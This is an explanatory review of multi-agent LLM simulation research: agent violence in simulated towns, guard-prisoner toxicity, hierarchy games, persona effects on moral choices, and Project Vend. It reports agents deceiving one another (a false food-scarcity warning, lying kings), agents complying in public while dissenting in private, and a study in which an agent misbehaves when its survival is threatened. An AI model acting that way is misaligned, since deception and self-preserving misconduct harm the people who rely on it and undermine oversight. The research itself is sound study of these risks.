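Emergence AI has an interest in how readers interpret the results. The company concludes in its post that there appears to be no reliable way to constrain such agents through neural networks alone, and that formally verified safety systems must become a foundation of autonomous AI. It also invites others to collaborate on the platform. However, one of its towns recorded no violence over 15 days, though its agents were constrained by nothing stronger than a prompt, which fits poorly with such a general conclusion.

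### Whether scarcity makes copies fight

All five towns had the same shortage of credits, so they cannot show the effect of scarcity. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, instead varied the conditions and ran every agent on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Twenty agents started on a 50 by 50 grid with 50 units of energy each. They lost one unit per step, regained energy by eating, and lived for at most 100 steps. They could give energy to a neighbour, take it, have offspring, and leave written notes for others. The study tested eight conditions, running each five times for up to 3,000 steps.

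Post-training was expected to make the agents cooperative, so the simulation was designed to offset this. In most conditions, agents had numerical personality traits, including honesty and dominance, which their offspring inherited with small random changes. The prompt also told agents that they had no set goal and were free to cooperate, compete or fight.

Antagonistic acts were rare in every condition, and agents shared energy in all of them, but fights did occur. In one run, an agent called being11 took energy from being14 in the first few steps. Being14 took energy back and warned that it would defend itself, and being11 then logged the thefts and moved away. Another agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and its reasoning showed that it hoped to keep others out of its way.

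Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs and tagged each agent's behaviour. The researchers report the following about aggression:

- It was highest, at 0.12 tags per agent, when agents could write notes but could not see anyone's notes. Altruism was at its lowest in this condition, at 0.31, which is still more than twice the figure for aggression.
- It was next highest, at 0.093, when food was plentiful and spread evenly over the grid. Agents there also defended territory more than in the other conditions.

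Agents therefore fought more when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. Agents in the plentiful world also remembered 20 steps, compared with one in the main condition, but memory alone cannot explain the difference, because a condition with scarce food and the longer memory had less aggression than the plentiful world. The researchers think that having enough to eat allowed agents to defend an area. Agents in the plentiful world also met more often and interacted more outside their own groups, which would have given them more chances to quarrel.

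*TerraLingua* also describes what may be factions that the experiment did not set up. Around step 2,600 of one run, agents posted orders that everyone must report to a command hub, along with a protocol for dominating the grid and neutralising rival groups. Agents also posted manifestos for free association in response. By step 2,790, a new order threatened to destroy unauthorised collaboration. No founding agent could have been alive by then, since 2,600 steps is at least 26 lifetimes, and the inherited traits had had many generations to drift. Agents with the same weights may have divided over who should rule, or a few dominant agents may have been writing threats. The examples show what the agents wrote, but not whether any of them attacked.

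An earlier study suggests that scarcity can have the opposite effect. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ran a similar grid world in which agents could attack and kill each other for resources. They reported that agents shared when resources were plentiful, but that attack rates passed 80% in the strongest models under extreme scarcity. The two studies used different models and different degrees of hunger, and *TerraLingua*'s agents could also cooperate to relieve a shortage by recording where the food was. Copies may organise when scarcity is moderate and fight when only some of them can survive.

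### The model, the incentives or the agents' differences

Of the three, the model has the strongest evidence behind it. Agents with the same roles and rules, in the same town, committed no crimes on one model and hundreds on another, and the company found the same broad pattern when it repeated the runs. The difference also appears within a single role, risk researcher, where violations made up 0.07% of the agent's actions on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% on Grok in the Grok town.

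This counts against the claim that copies are too harmonious. All four developers trained their models to be helpful assistants, yet copies of two of the models attacked each other several times a day.

Incentives also matter. Of the 237 crimes the paper counts in the mixed town, only 24 were thefts, which suggests that hunger was not the main cause. Another 55 were arson, which earns no credits, and the remaining 158 were violence, which the prompt had listed as a way to restore influence. The agents may have been responding more to that part of the prompt than to any shortage. The Claude agents faced the same incentives and mostly passed laws, so the effect of an incentive seems to depend on how inclined the model is to act on it.

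Differences between agents help to explain who fights. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a far wider spread than the gap between the Gemini and Grok towns. Anchor, whose role was to stir up conflict, had the lowest rate, so the written roles do not explain the spread. Events between Flora and Mira during the run are a likelier cause. But agents differed in every town, including the peaceful one, so differences alone do not cause conflict between copies.

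Researchers could test this ranking by removing the sentence that rewards punching from the Gemini town's prompt, then giving all ten agents the same role and traits. If the crimes continued after both changes, the model would be the main cause. If they stopped after the first, much of the violence would have come from the prompt.

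## Antisocial behaviour that follows from assigned rank

Every resident of Emergence AI's towns had one vote and much the same powers. Many companies instead arrange their agents in ranks, with one agent giving instructions and others carrying them out. If all the agents run on one model, rank alone could set copies against each other.

An assigned rank is a position that experimenters write into an agent's prompt, placing it above or below another agent in authority. The farmers and miners in Project Sid had no assigned rank, since they took up their roles during the run and none of them could command the rest. Rank also differs from personality, because the line "You are a guard" gives an agent a position without describing how it should behave, as an instruction to be merciless would. *Belief in Authority* (2026), a study of agents that evaluate text together, separates authority based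 on formal position, such as a judge's or a foreman's, from authority based on respect or expertise, such as a mentor's or an attorney's. This section concerns authority based on position.

### A guard and a prisoner

In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues put two agents running on the same model in a simulated prison, one as the guard and one as the prisoner. They based it on the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which college students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended it early.

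The guard's goal was always to keep control of the prison and avoid rebellion and insubordination. The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or the guard's help to escape. The guard's personality was abusive, respectful or blank (not mentioned in the prompt), and the prisoner's was rebellious, peaceful or blank. Some prompts also warned that the conversation might become abusive, and some told the agents that researchers were replicating the Stanford experiment and could stop it.

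Combining these variations with five models gave 200 scenarios. Campedelli and colleagues ran each one ten times, for 2,000 conversations of 19 messages each, in which the guard spoke first and last. The models were Llama 3, Orca 2, Command R, Mistral and Mixtral, all open models that are now old.

In 90.5% of Mistral's conversations and 72.75% of Mixtral's, an agent switched roles or wrote the other agent's lines. Campedelli and colleagues dropped both models, then excluded 207 flawed conversations from the other three, which left 993.

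Thirteen researchers judged whether the prisoner got what it wanted. Two read each conversation, and another settled disagreements. A conditional promise, such as an offer to ask a supervisor, counted as success. Prisoners won the extra yard time in 65% of Llama 3's valid conversations, 50.5% of Command R's and 23% of Orca 2's, but won an escape in at most 6.5% for any model. Most of Llama 3's and Command R's prisoners never asked to escape, even though the prompt made this their goal.

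Campedelli and colleagues measured hostility with two classifiers, one that estimates how likely a message is to be toxic and another that scores harassment and violence. They counted a message as toxic if its score passed 0.5.

### How harsh an ordinary guard was

In Campedelli and colleagues' study, guards were more toxic than prisoners in almost every scenario, including those in which neither agent had a personality. This is the study's most cited finding because the guards without personalities had not been told to be cruel. The paper shows the toxicity of agents without personalities only in a chart, but its regression gives a sense of the level.

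The study estimates that an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points compared with a guard given no personality, while a respectful guard lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points and a peaceful prisoner by almost 3. From this, the study suggests that submissiveness may fuel a guard's abuse, but its design cannot support that suggestion. Guards without a personality always faced prisoners without one, so no comparison separates the effect of giving the guard a personality from that of giving the prisoner one.

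Abusive guards made conversations about 38 points more toxic than respectful guards did, while rebellious prisoners made them only about 8 points more toxic than peaceful prisoners did. The guard's personality therefore affected toxicity about five times as much as the prisoner's.

Adding the estimates for both agents also shows how far each pair was from the blank pair:

| Guard | Prisoner | Toxic messages compared with the blank pair |
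|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Rebellious | +36 points |
| Abusive | Peaceful | +28 points |
| Respectful | Rebellious | −2 points |
| Respectful | Peaceful | −10 points |

The pair given ranks but no personalities was much closer in toxicity to the pairs with a respectful guard than to those with an abusive one. Probably at least 10% of its messages were toxic, since the most peaceful pair's share was about ten percentage points lower and can't be negative. Rank without a personality therefore came with some hostility, but far less than an instruction to be abusive did.

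Rank may not have caused even this much. Campedelli and colleagues did not test a pair of equals for comparison, such as two cellmates who wanted the same blanket. The blank guard's goal also mentioned rebellion and insubordination, which suggested trouble before the prisoner had written anything.

The researchers also gave the two agents opposed goals, so the conflict over yard time was built into the setup. They did not request the hostile language, and the guard faced no penalty for using it.

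### Pressure on agents of equal rank

SociA, a series of simulations by the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui, puts groups of agents under an authority from outside the group. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) describes a version in which ten agents talk for 16 turns while an automated facilitator follows a script. The script begins with harmless topics and moves on to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. Agents can talk to everyone, whisper to particular agents or write a monologue that only the researcher reads.

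Agents' private monologues sometimes contradicted their public statements. Fukui reports examples in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis: Pastoral Power* (2026), from smaller groups of four agents over seven simulated days. In one pattern, an agent publicly affirmed the group's commitment to human rights, privately expressed embarrassment about the discussion and doubt about whether to be truthful, and then returned to the language of consensus. Among Llama 3.3 70B agents with the longest ethical instructions, 67% of monologues in an initial sample of five runs conflicted with the agent's preceding public statement in this way. In a matching English condition with no such instructions, none did. On each turn, an agent could either talk or write a monologue, so more private writing also meant less public speech.

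Fukui combines the channels in a dissociation index:

dissociation = *z*(monologue) + *z*(protective language) − *z*(sexual language)

Here *z* is how many standard deviations a measure is from its average. The index is meant to detect agents that comply in public while withdrawing in private. But agents that were behaving well would also use protective words and produce little sexual content, so a high score is not itself evidence of harm.

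Fukui compared Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over more than 600 runs, and the results varied a great deal between models. A short list of ethical rules raised dissociation in Llama's Japanese runs, and adding reasons for the rules lowered it again. The full pattern did not appear in Llama's English runs or in any other model.

In writing about the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 45 phrases per run that suggested deliberation, such as "from her perspective", and Qwen used about 40, compared with fewer than 10 for Llama and GPT-4o mini. Claude's agents also mentioned one another's names and circumstances far more often than the other models' agents did, partly because they wrote more. These are all keyword counts, so they don't show how the models reached their answers.

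Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis: Language-Dependent Reversal* (2026) varied how many agents in a group of ten had instructions to refuse coercion and protect others. Having more of these agents lowered a measure of collective breakdown in English but raised it in Japanese.

In the four-agent study, groups made up only of copies of GPT-4o or only of copies of Grok-2 scored worse in Japanese than the same models did in mixed groups with hidden censorship. Fukui suggests that having no other model in the group may itself be harmful. However, the uniform groups also had no censorship, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group makeup. Neither model's difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

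SociA shows that copies of equal rank can withdraw or give in under pressure from above, but it does not test whether rank makes one copy abuse another.

### Leaders, bosses and kings

Later work has tested rank among agents on newer models and in different settings. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), Fukui gave groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no hierarchy. The groups faced a coercive communal-living scenario that ended with a decision to force someone out into sub-zero cold.

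Groups with a visible leader scored slightly lower on dissociation than groups of equals (−0.34 against −0.08), although Fukui had predicted they would score higher. The difference could easily be chance. Groups with a hidden coordinator scored 0.65. The coordinator wrote more private monologue and spoke less in public, while visible leaders dominated the discussion. This was partly to be expected, because the coordinator's prompt described its role as working behind the scenes.

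This is some evidence that rank alone does not necessarily make a newer model hostile. But the study measured withdrawal, not abuse, and the lead agent had a cooperative persona in every run. In a separate code-review task, every group found at least one planted error, so a company that checked only the finished work would have missed the differences between the groups.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested games in which rank changed how agents could take money from a shared pool. Four agents on one model shared $120 for up to 12 rounds. After everyone had taken money, the remainder doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. In the equal game, each agent could take up to $30 a round. A boss had the same limit but chose after seeing what the three workers had taken. A king also chose last and could take everything left. In a final version, the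 king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool.

The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
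| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Copies of a model that shared well as equals often failed once one of them had more power. GPT-5's pool collapsed under every king, while the older GPT-4o's survived unless the king could lie, so newer models did not reliably do better.

The king's greed was also bad for the king. Each agent's payoff in a round was

payoff = amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

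Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 + 15 = $20, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 but ends the game. Taking everything in the first round would therefore gain the king $5 but lose it about $20 in each of the next 11 rounds. A selfish king that planned ahead would wait until the last round, as GPT-4o's and o3's kings did in the surviving runs that Borah illustrates. The collapses harmed the peasants, but they are better evidence that the king planned poorly than that it was hostile to the peasants.

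### Rank or a familiar story

The guards' harshness has two main explanations. Having authority may lead one copy to mistreat another, whatever the position is called. Or the words "guard" and "prisoner" may lead the model to write the kind of scene that usually follows them, since its training text includes many stories about cruel guards and accounts of the Stanford prison experiment.

When a model reproduces the results of a famous experiment, it is especially hard to rule out that it is repeating what it has read. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) notes that the ultimatum game, a much-studied experiment on dividing money, probably appears often in training data.

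*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes the abuse that followed from roles alone as a parallel to the Stanford prison experiment, but it is disputed whether roles alone produced the students' behaviour. In the study of language effects, Fukui points out that the Stanford experimenters actively shaped that behaviour with continuing directives. If the students needed such coaching, agents that turn harsh without it resemble the popular account of the experiment more than the experiment itself.

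Hostile guards usually began that way, then stayed equally hostile or calmed down. Abusive guards were no gentler with peaceful prisoners, and statistical tests found little sign that one agent's hostility predicted the other's next message. The guards seem to have acted out a character from the start instead of responding to the prisoner, which also fits the story explanation. But each agent sent only nine or ten messages, so the tests could easily have missed a real reaction.

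Naming the Stanford experiment in the prompt made little difference, but this may not count against the story explanation. The same notice told agents that the researchers would stop the study if it became indecent, which could have offset any encouragement from the name. The words "guard" and "prisoner" may also have been enough to evoke the story on their own.

A better test would vary the labels and the power separately:

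| | Familiar labels: guard and prisoner | Unfamiliar labels: agent A and agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent controls the other's privileges | The original situation | Rank without the story |
| Neither controls the other | The story without rank | Neither |

An experiment could separate the effect of rank from that of labels by varying whether one agent controls the other and whether the agents are called guard and prisoner. Rank would be the cause if hostility appeared wherever one agent had control, and the labels would be the cause if it appeared wherever they were used. All four conditions would need the same neutral goal, with no mention of insubordination, and the agents should have no assigned personalities.

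The unfamiliar version would also need a different setting. If agent A decides when agent B may leave a locked room, the model will probably recognise a prison whatever the agents are called. Control over something like computing time would be better, and the researchers could ask a separate copy of the model what the situation resembles. Ordinary job titles would not solve the problem, because they also have familiar scripts. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) uses pairs such as principal and teacher or judge and lawyer, and Project Vend uses a manager and a shopkeeper. These roles are useful for studying workplaces, but the model already knows how they usually behave.

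Even if the story explanation is right, changing a title could change how one copy treats another, so a developer could reduce the hostility by choosing different titles. If authority itself is the cause, the developer would have to limit what the higher-ranked agent can do.

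## Whether the differences reach values and high-stakes choices

One copy may treat another harshly because experimenters gave it a title such as "guard." A blunt miner and a cheerful baker may both believe that nobody should poison the neighbours' well. Copies would have more reason to disagree about important decisions if their personas and histories also gave them different values.

An agent's descriptions of itself are weak evidence on this point (see the section on measurement), and its actions are better evidence. Neither shows which choices the model's copies would keep making whatever persona, memory or wording the prompt contains. If every copy refuses to poison the well under every description anyone tries, the refusal comes from the model rather than the miner's character.

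The inference from different personalities to divided copies has four steps:

1. Agents built on one model score differently on tests of personality and values.
2. Those scores predict what the agents do.
3. The agents also act differently when the stakes are high.
4. Therefore copies would split on weighty matters.

The third step needs its own evidence, because an agent could be stingy with bread and generous in a famine.

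### Different answers to moral questions

The first premise is largely true of agents with written personas. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 characters each. Every character answered a 30-question moral questionnaire ten times, rating from 0 to 5 how much it cared about things such as harm, loyalty and authority. Costa and colleagues then measured how much the answers varied between characters and how much each character's answers varied across repetitions.

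The standard deviation of moral answers between characters was 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Repeated answers from one character varied by about 0.3 points in the least steady models and by about 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave clearly different moral answers when it switched characters, though its answers were nearly the same each time it played a given character.

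However, the prompt told the models to role-play, and their answers had no consequences. The models could therefore have answered consistently without holding the values they expressed.

### Agents that edit their own values

An agent's experiences might also change the values it professes. MicroVerse, a simulation that Ng and colleagues published in August 2026, gives agents a way to record such changes. It puts 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they die if they run out of water. Their personas range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Veyra, a medic, will not refuse aid to the dying, while Skarn, a raider, believes the strong eat.

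Each agent has two identity files that list its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One file is fixed, and the other starts as a copy that the agent can edit. When an agent has stored enough important memories, the harness shows the model both files and some of those memories, and the model decides whether to revise the editable one. The simulated world does not enforce these moral boundaries, so an agent that says it will never harm anyone can still attack a nearby agent.

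In the main pilot, Ng and colleagues ran the desert simulation nine times, with three levels of water loss and up to 300 steps per run. Agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale, a water trader whose persona was "constitutionally allergic to charity", never completed a trade. It revised its identity five times in one run and ended up describing itself as capable of self-deception.

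The reflection prompt had the model compare an old description of the agent with a current one and decide whether the agent had changed. That encourages this sort of confession, even though the prompt did not mention self-deception. Ng and colleagues also sorted the boundaries into themes after seeing them, without independent raters.

A second study varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect. All 25 agents ran for 40 steps at each of three thresholds. Only eight of the 75 identities changed, five at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest, as one would expect if the threshold mostly controls how many chances an agent gets to change. The other 67 ended with the values they had been given.

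Ng and colleagues had predicted that ruthless agents would add rules protecting others more often than helpful agents would add antisocial ones, because post-training favours harmless behaviour. The ruthless agents moved that way only slightly. In the one set of pilot runs broken down by persona, the seven ruthless agents gained a net nine boundaries under the mildest water loss. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and excluded rules about the agent itself, the net gain in rules protecting others was one. In the threshold study, it was two at each of the lower thresholds and zero at the highest.

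These rules are hard to interpret because the experiment had no agents without personas. If agents without personas also wrote one or two such rules, the ruthless agents would only have been doing what any copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 does in that desert. If they wrote none, the ruthless personas might have led the agents to write the rules, perhaps because training a model to be harmless makes it resist a ruthless role. Showing the model both identity files could also have implied that it ought to have changed.

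Deaths also make the record harder to interpret, because dead agents cannot reflect. In the same set of pilot runs, three of the 25 agents survived the mildest condition and none survived the other two. Mire, a ruthless character that started with no moral boundaries, survived four of its nine pilot runs, while agents in the two helpful groups survived about 5% of theirs. This might mean that personas affected conduct when lives were at stake, but Mire is a single character and also had a different position on the map.

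MicroVerse shows that a few agents reworded their stated values, but Ng and colleagues do not claim that the new rules changed what the agents did.

### From scores to conduct

The second premise is the weakest. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

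Han and colleagues also gave the models an agreeable persona. In the corresponding task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw a user's contrary opinion and could change its answer to conform. In a statistical model used to detect the persona, questionnaire scores had a coefficient of 3.95, while conforming had a coefficient of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-control but barely changed risk-taking in a card game. However, each persona was written in three ways, and at least one version of the agreeable persona did have a detectable effect on conforming.

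Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in MicroVerse, is a partial exception. When Kocielnik and colleagues tested models, it was one of two whose answers to specific questions still predicted their behaviour in a separate conversation. The correlation between its answers and its behaviour was .75 within one conversation and .65 across separate ones. Personas made its self-descriptions less reliable, lowering the second figure by 0.25, but it still described itself better than most models did.

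The same experiment provides a rough test of which behaviours come from the model rather than its context. Kocielnik and colleagues compared a model's behaviour just after it answered a questionnaire with its behaviour in a fresh conversation. The correlation between the two was .98 for implicit bias, .45 for honesty and −.02 for flattery. Training seems to have fixed the biases, since a few earlier questions made almost no difference to them, whereas the amount of flattery depended on the context. Copies with different histories should therefore differ more in how much they flatter than in their implicit biases.

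Agents with personas also misjudge how much their characters matter. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used the trust game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger. The amount sent triples, and the stranger chooses how much to return. Three open models, now old, first predicted how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent. Each model then played the game as 50 characters.

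When the models predicted in dollars, they greatly overestimated the effect of personality. They predicted that open and closed-minded characters would send very different sums, but sent much more similar sums when playing them. The predicted share of variation in giving explained by openness was about 55 percentage points larger than the actual share. For conscientiousness, the overestimate was 40 to 49 points.

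The models were better at predicting which groups would give more. The typical rank correlation between predicted and actual order ranged from 0 to .83 across the three models and three ways of asking. The correlations are coarse because a trait with only two levels, such as citizenship, can score only 1 or −1.

Mannekote and colleagues also put a model's own predictions into the prompt before it played. This raised the correlation from .50 to .80 for the larger Llama model and from .40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered Gemma's from .40 to about zero. Identity files like the ones in MicroVerse similarly keep an agent's statements about itself in view when it acts. An agent's self-description might therefore come to guide its behaviour on some models but not on others.

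A more direct approach is to measure traits from agents' behaviour instead of questionnaires. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives traits from records of what agents did in use and keeps only those that are stable and distinguish one model from another. Researchers could apply the same method to copies of one model by testing whether a month of an agent's actions distinguishes it from the other copies.

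### Whom to blame and whom to save

Experiments on the third premise mostly use moral dilemmas. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 131 real disputes from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. It includes only cases that had divided human judges. Four models judged each case with 500 different personas, on a scale from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

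GPT-4o averaged 2.86 with no persona and below 3 for every group of personas, whatever their age, nationality, politics or personality. Authoritarian-right characters blamed the author most and libertarian-left characters least, but every group leaned the same way on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern, while Qwen3 did not.

An average over 131 disputes can hide a lot of disagreement about individual ones, so this may be weaker evidence of common values across personas than it looks. Copies of one model did reach opposite verdicts on some cases. Liu and colleagues then had pairs of these opposed personas debate, and some pairs ended in agreement. Libertarian personas reached consensus more often than authoritarian ones, and so did personas high in openness or agreeableness.

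The stakes are higher in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 under seven pairs of opposed personas, such as old and young or conservative and progressive. They expressed the choices as nine preferences, each from −1 to 1, such as for saving the young or people of high status. The gap between two personas is

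distance = √(Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two personas' values for preference *i*.

For GPT-4o, the gap between the conservative and progressive personas was 0.48. A gap of that size could come from one preference moving by 0.48 or from all nine moving by 0.16 each. Much of this gap came from the preference about social status. The conservative persona favoured people of high status, and the progressive persona reversed the preference that GPT-4o showed with no persona. No preference changed direction among the human groups in the original experiment. The other personas changed GPT-4o's choices much less.

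The two older models shifted more, and in some respects they shifted in the same direction whatever the persona. For example, personas tended to weaken the models' preference for saving humans over pets. A shift that goes the same way under every persona probably doesn't reflect each character's values. The models may just answer less carefully when given a persona.

### What an argument can change

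An agent that follows a persona may only be obeying instructions, so accumulated context is a better test of whether an agent's own history can change its values. Geng, Chen and colleagues used no personas in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). They asked models about moral dilemmas and possibly unsafe requests, had them either debate a different model for ten rounds or read its attempts to persuade them, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might.

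| Model and activity | Stated positions that changed | Choices of action that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, one-sided persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one-sided persuasion | 27.2% | 37.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated positions, so a questionnaire would have underestimated the effect. Stated positions changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions and 23.3% of its actions after reading long political texts.

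Chance changes in answers when a question is asked again are unlikely to explain the 54.7% figure. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political positions after doing its own research on a topic, although the questions were different.

These figures don't apply directly to a town of copies. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models from different developers often disagree, and answers to such questions are probably easier to change. They also measured change from a starting point, not difference between copies. If the same argument persuades every copy, they all change their minds but still agree. They diverge only if they hear different arguments, as agents with separate lives would. A long simulation would also usually reduce a ten-round debate to a few lines of memory, which might weaken its effect.

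Fewer studies cover choices about survival and power. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that manages a company's financial files properly in normal conditions but misbehaves when its survival is threatened. The researchers could raise or lower this misbehaviour with a persona vector, a direction like the assistant axis that corresponds to a trait, here self-preservation. This shows that a trait inside the model can affect high-stakes choices, but not that two copies would differ enough in that trait to act differently after a few weeks of running different shops. Testing this would mean giving copies with different personas or histories the same chance to take control of something, and no one seems to have done so.

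### A vote in the village council

A made-up example shows how agents can differ in character and still decide alike. Five agents on one model sit on a village council. Let *s* be the lean that all copies share on a question and *d* be the shift that an agent's own persona and memories add. The chance that the agent votes yes is

*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* + *d*)))

One motion is to poison a rival village's well. Post-training has made the model lean strongly against this, so *s* is −3. Another motion is to admit thirty refugees while grain is running low. The model doesn't lean either way on this, so *s* is 0. The agents' shifts are the same for both motions.

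| Agent | Manner in the meeting | *d* | Votes to poison the well | Votes to admit the refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Blunt, calls the others soft | +1 | 12% | 73% |
| Farmer | Anxious, talks about the harvest | +0.5 | 8% | 62% |
| Baker | Cheerful, praises every speaker | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| Guard | Formal, cites the village rules | −0.5 | 3% | 38% |
| Teacher | Long-winded, tells stories | −1 | 2% | 27% |

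In the debate on the well, the miner says that only a fool fouls water he may need himself, the guard finds a rule against it, and the teacher tells a story about a village that tried. A classifier could easily identify each speaker. Yet if the five agents vote independently, all of them vote no about 74% of the time, and the motion passes about once in 750 votes. In the vote on the refugees, the same five agents are unanimous less than 5% of the time.

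Both questions are serious, but the council splits on only one of them, because whether it splits depends on how strongly the agents' shared model leans to one side, not on how much is at stake.

A history is more likely to change the council's decision when all five agents share it. Suppose the rival village has killed the baker's brother, which raises the baker's shift on the well to +4. The baker now votes for poison 73% of the time, but the motion still fails about 99 times in 100. If all five agents believe a false report that raises everyone's shift by 3, the motion has an even chance of passing.

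### Common values or movable ones

On one view, copies of a model differ in style but share the same values. Personas change questionnaire answers far more than behavior, most models do not act as they describe themselves, and GPT-4o's many characters leaned the same way on average when they assigned blame. In Emergence AI's towns, the same ten characters committed hundreds of crimes when run on one model and none on another, so the model seemed to matter more than the written roles. If this view is right, a million copies would vote the same way even though they sounded different.

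The opposing view is that context can shift values too. One line about politics reversed one of GPT-4o's preferences about whom to save, and ten rounds of argument changed about 40% of the actions that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose. Alisch and colleagues' memory transplants moved ordinary agents more than halfway toward an authoritarian one on tests that included behaviour. If an agent keeps such a memory for months and acts on it, the result seems to be more than style, even if another copy with that memory would have done the same.

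The two views are more compatible than they seem, because they rely on different kinds of question. Results are steadiest for behaviour that training has firmly fixed, and they shift most on questions where models are divided or easily led. A difference in copies' personality scores is therefore poor evidence that they will disagree on questions where the model has a firm lean, though they may well disagree on weighty questions where it has none.

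No one knows how many important decisions fall into each group, and nearly all the evidence comes from choices in which the agent had nothing to lose. A stronger test would take agents from a long run, along with copies of the same model that have neither persona nor memory, and repeatedly give each the same choice with something to lose. An agent might have to decide whether to give up half its credits to keep a stranger alive, or whether to decline an offer to run the town treasury alone. If choices varied more between agents than across one agent's repeated trials, the agents' histories would have affected a choice that matters.

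## Manager and shopkeeper agents in Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude models run a shop with real customers and real money. The first shopkeeper kept giving things away, so Anthropic put a second agent in charge of it. This was a practical test of whether one copy of a model can correct another.

### Separate roles and independent judgement

Two agents have separate roles when they do different jobs. They have independent judgement when a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. A cashier and an accountant who learned arithmetic from the same faulty textbook have separate roles, but the accountant will miss many of the cashier's errors.

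Separate roles can help even if the agents are identical, because each agent handles less text and fewer tools. But a manager that approves another agent's decisions is useful only if it rejects the bad ones, so it should not be prone to the same mistakes.

### One agent and a fridge

In the first phase, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent named Claudius ran the shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the prompt told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves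 and also played the wholesalers without Claudius knowing.

Claudius lost money mainly by being agreeable. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one questioned this, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking their cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Over the month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*.

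Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, every copy of the model would have the same fault. The company also warned that in an economy with many such agents, agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

### Adding a manager

The second phase ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes three agents:

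| Agent | Job | Main tools | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Shopkeeper | Customer records, an inventory showing what each item cost, a web browser, payment links | Make a profit; check prices and delivery times before quoting them |
| Seymour Cash | Chief executive | Setting targets for Claudius and ruling on its requests | Put profit first |
| Clothius | Merchandise | Designing and ordering custom clothing and other items | Make what customers ask for |

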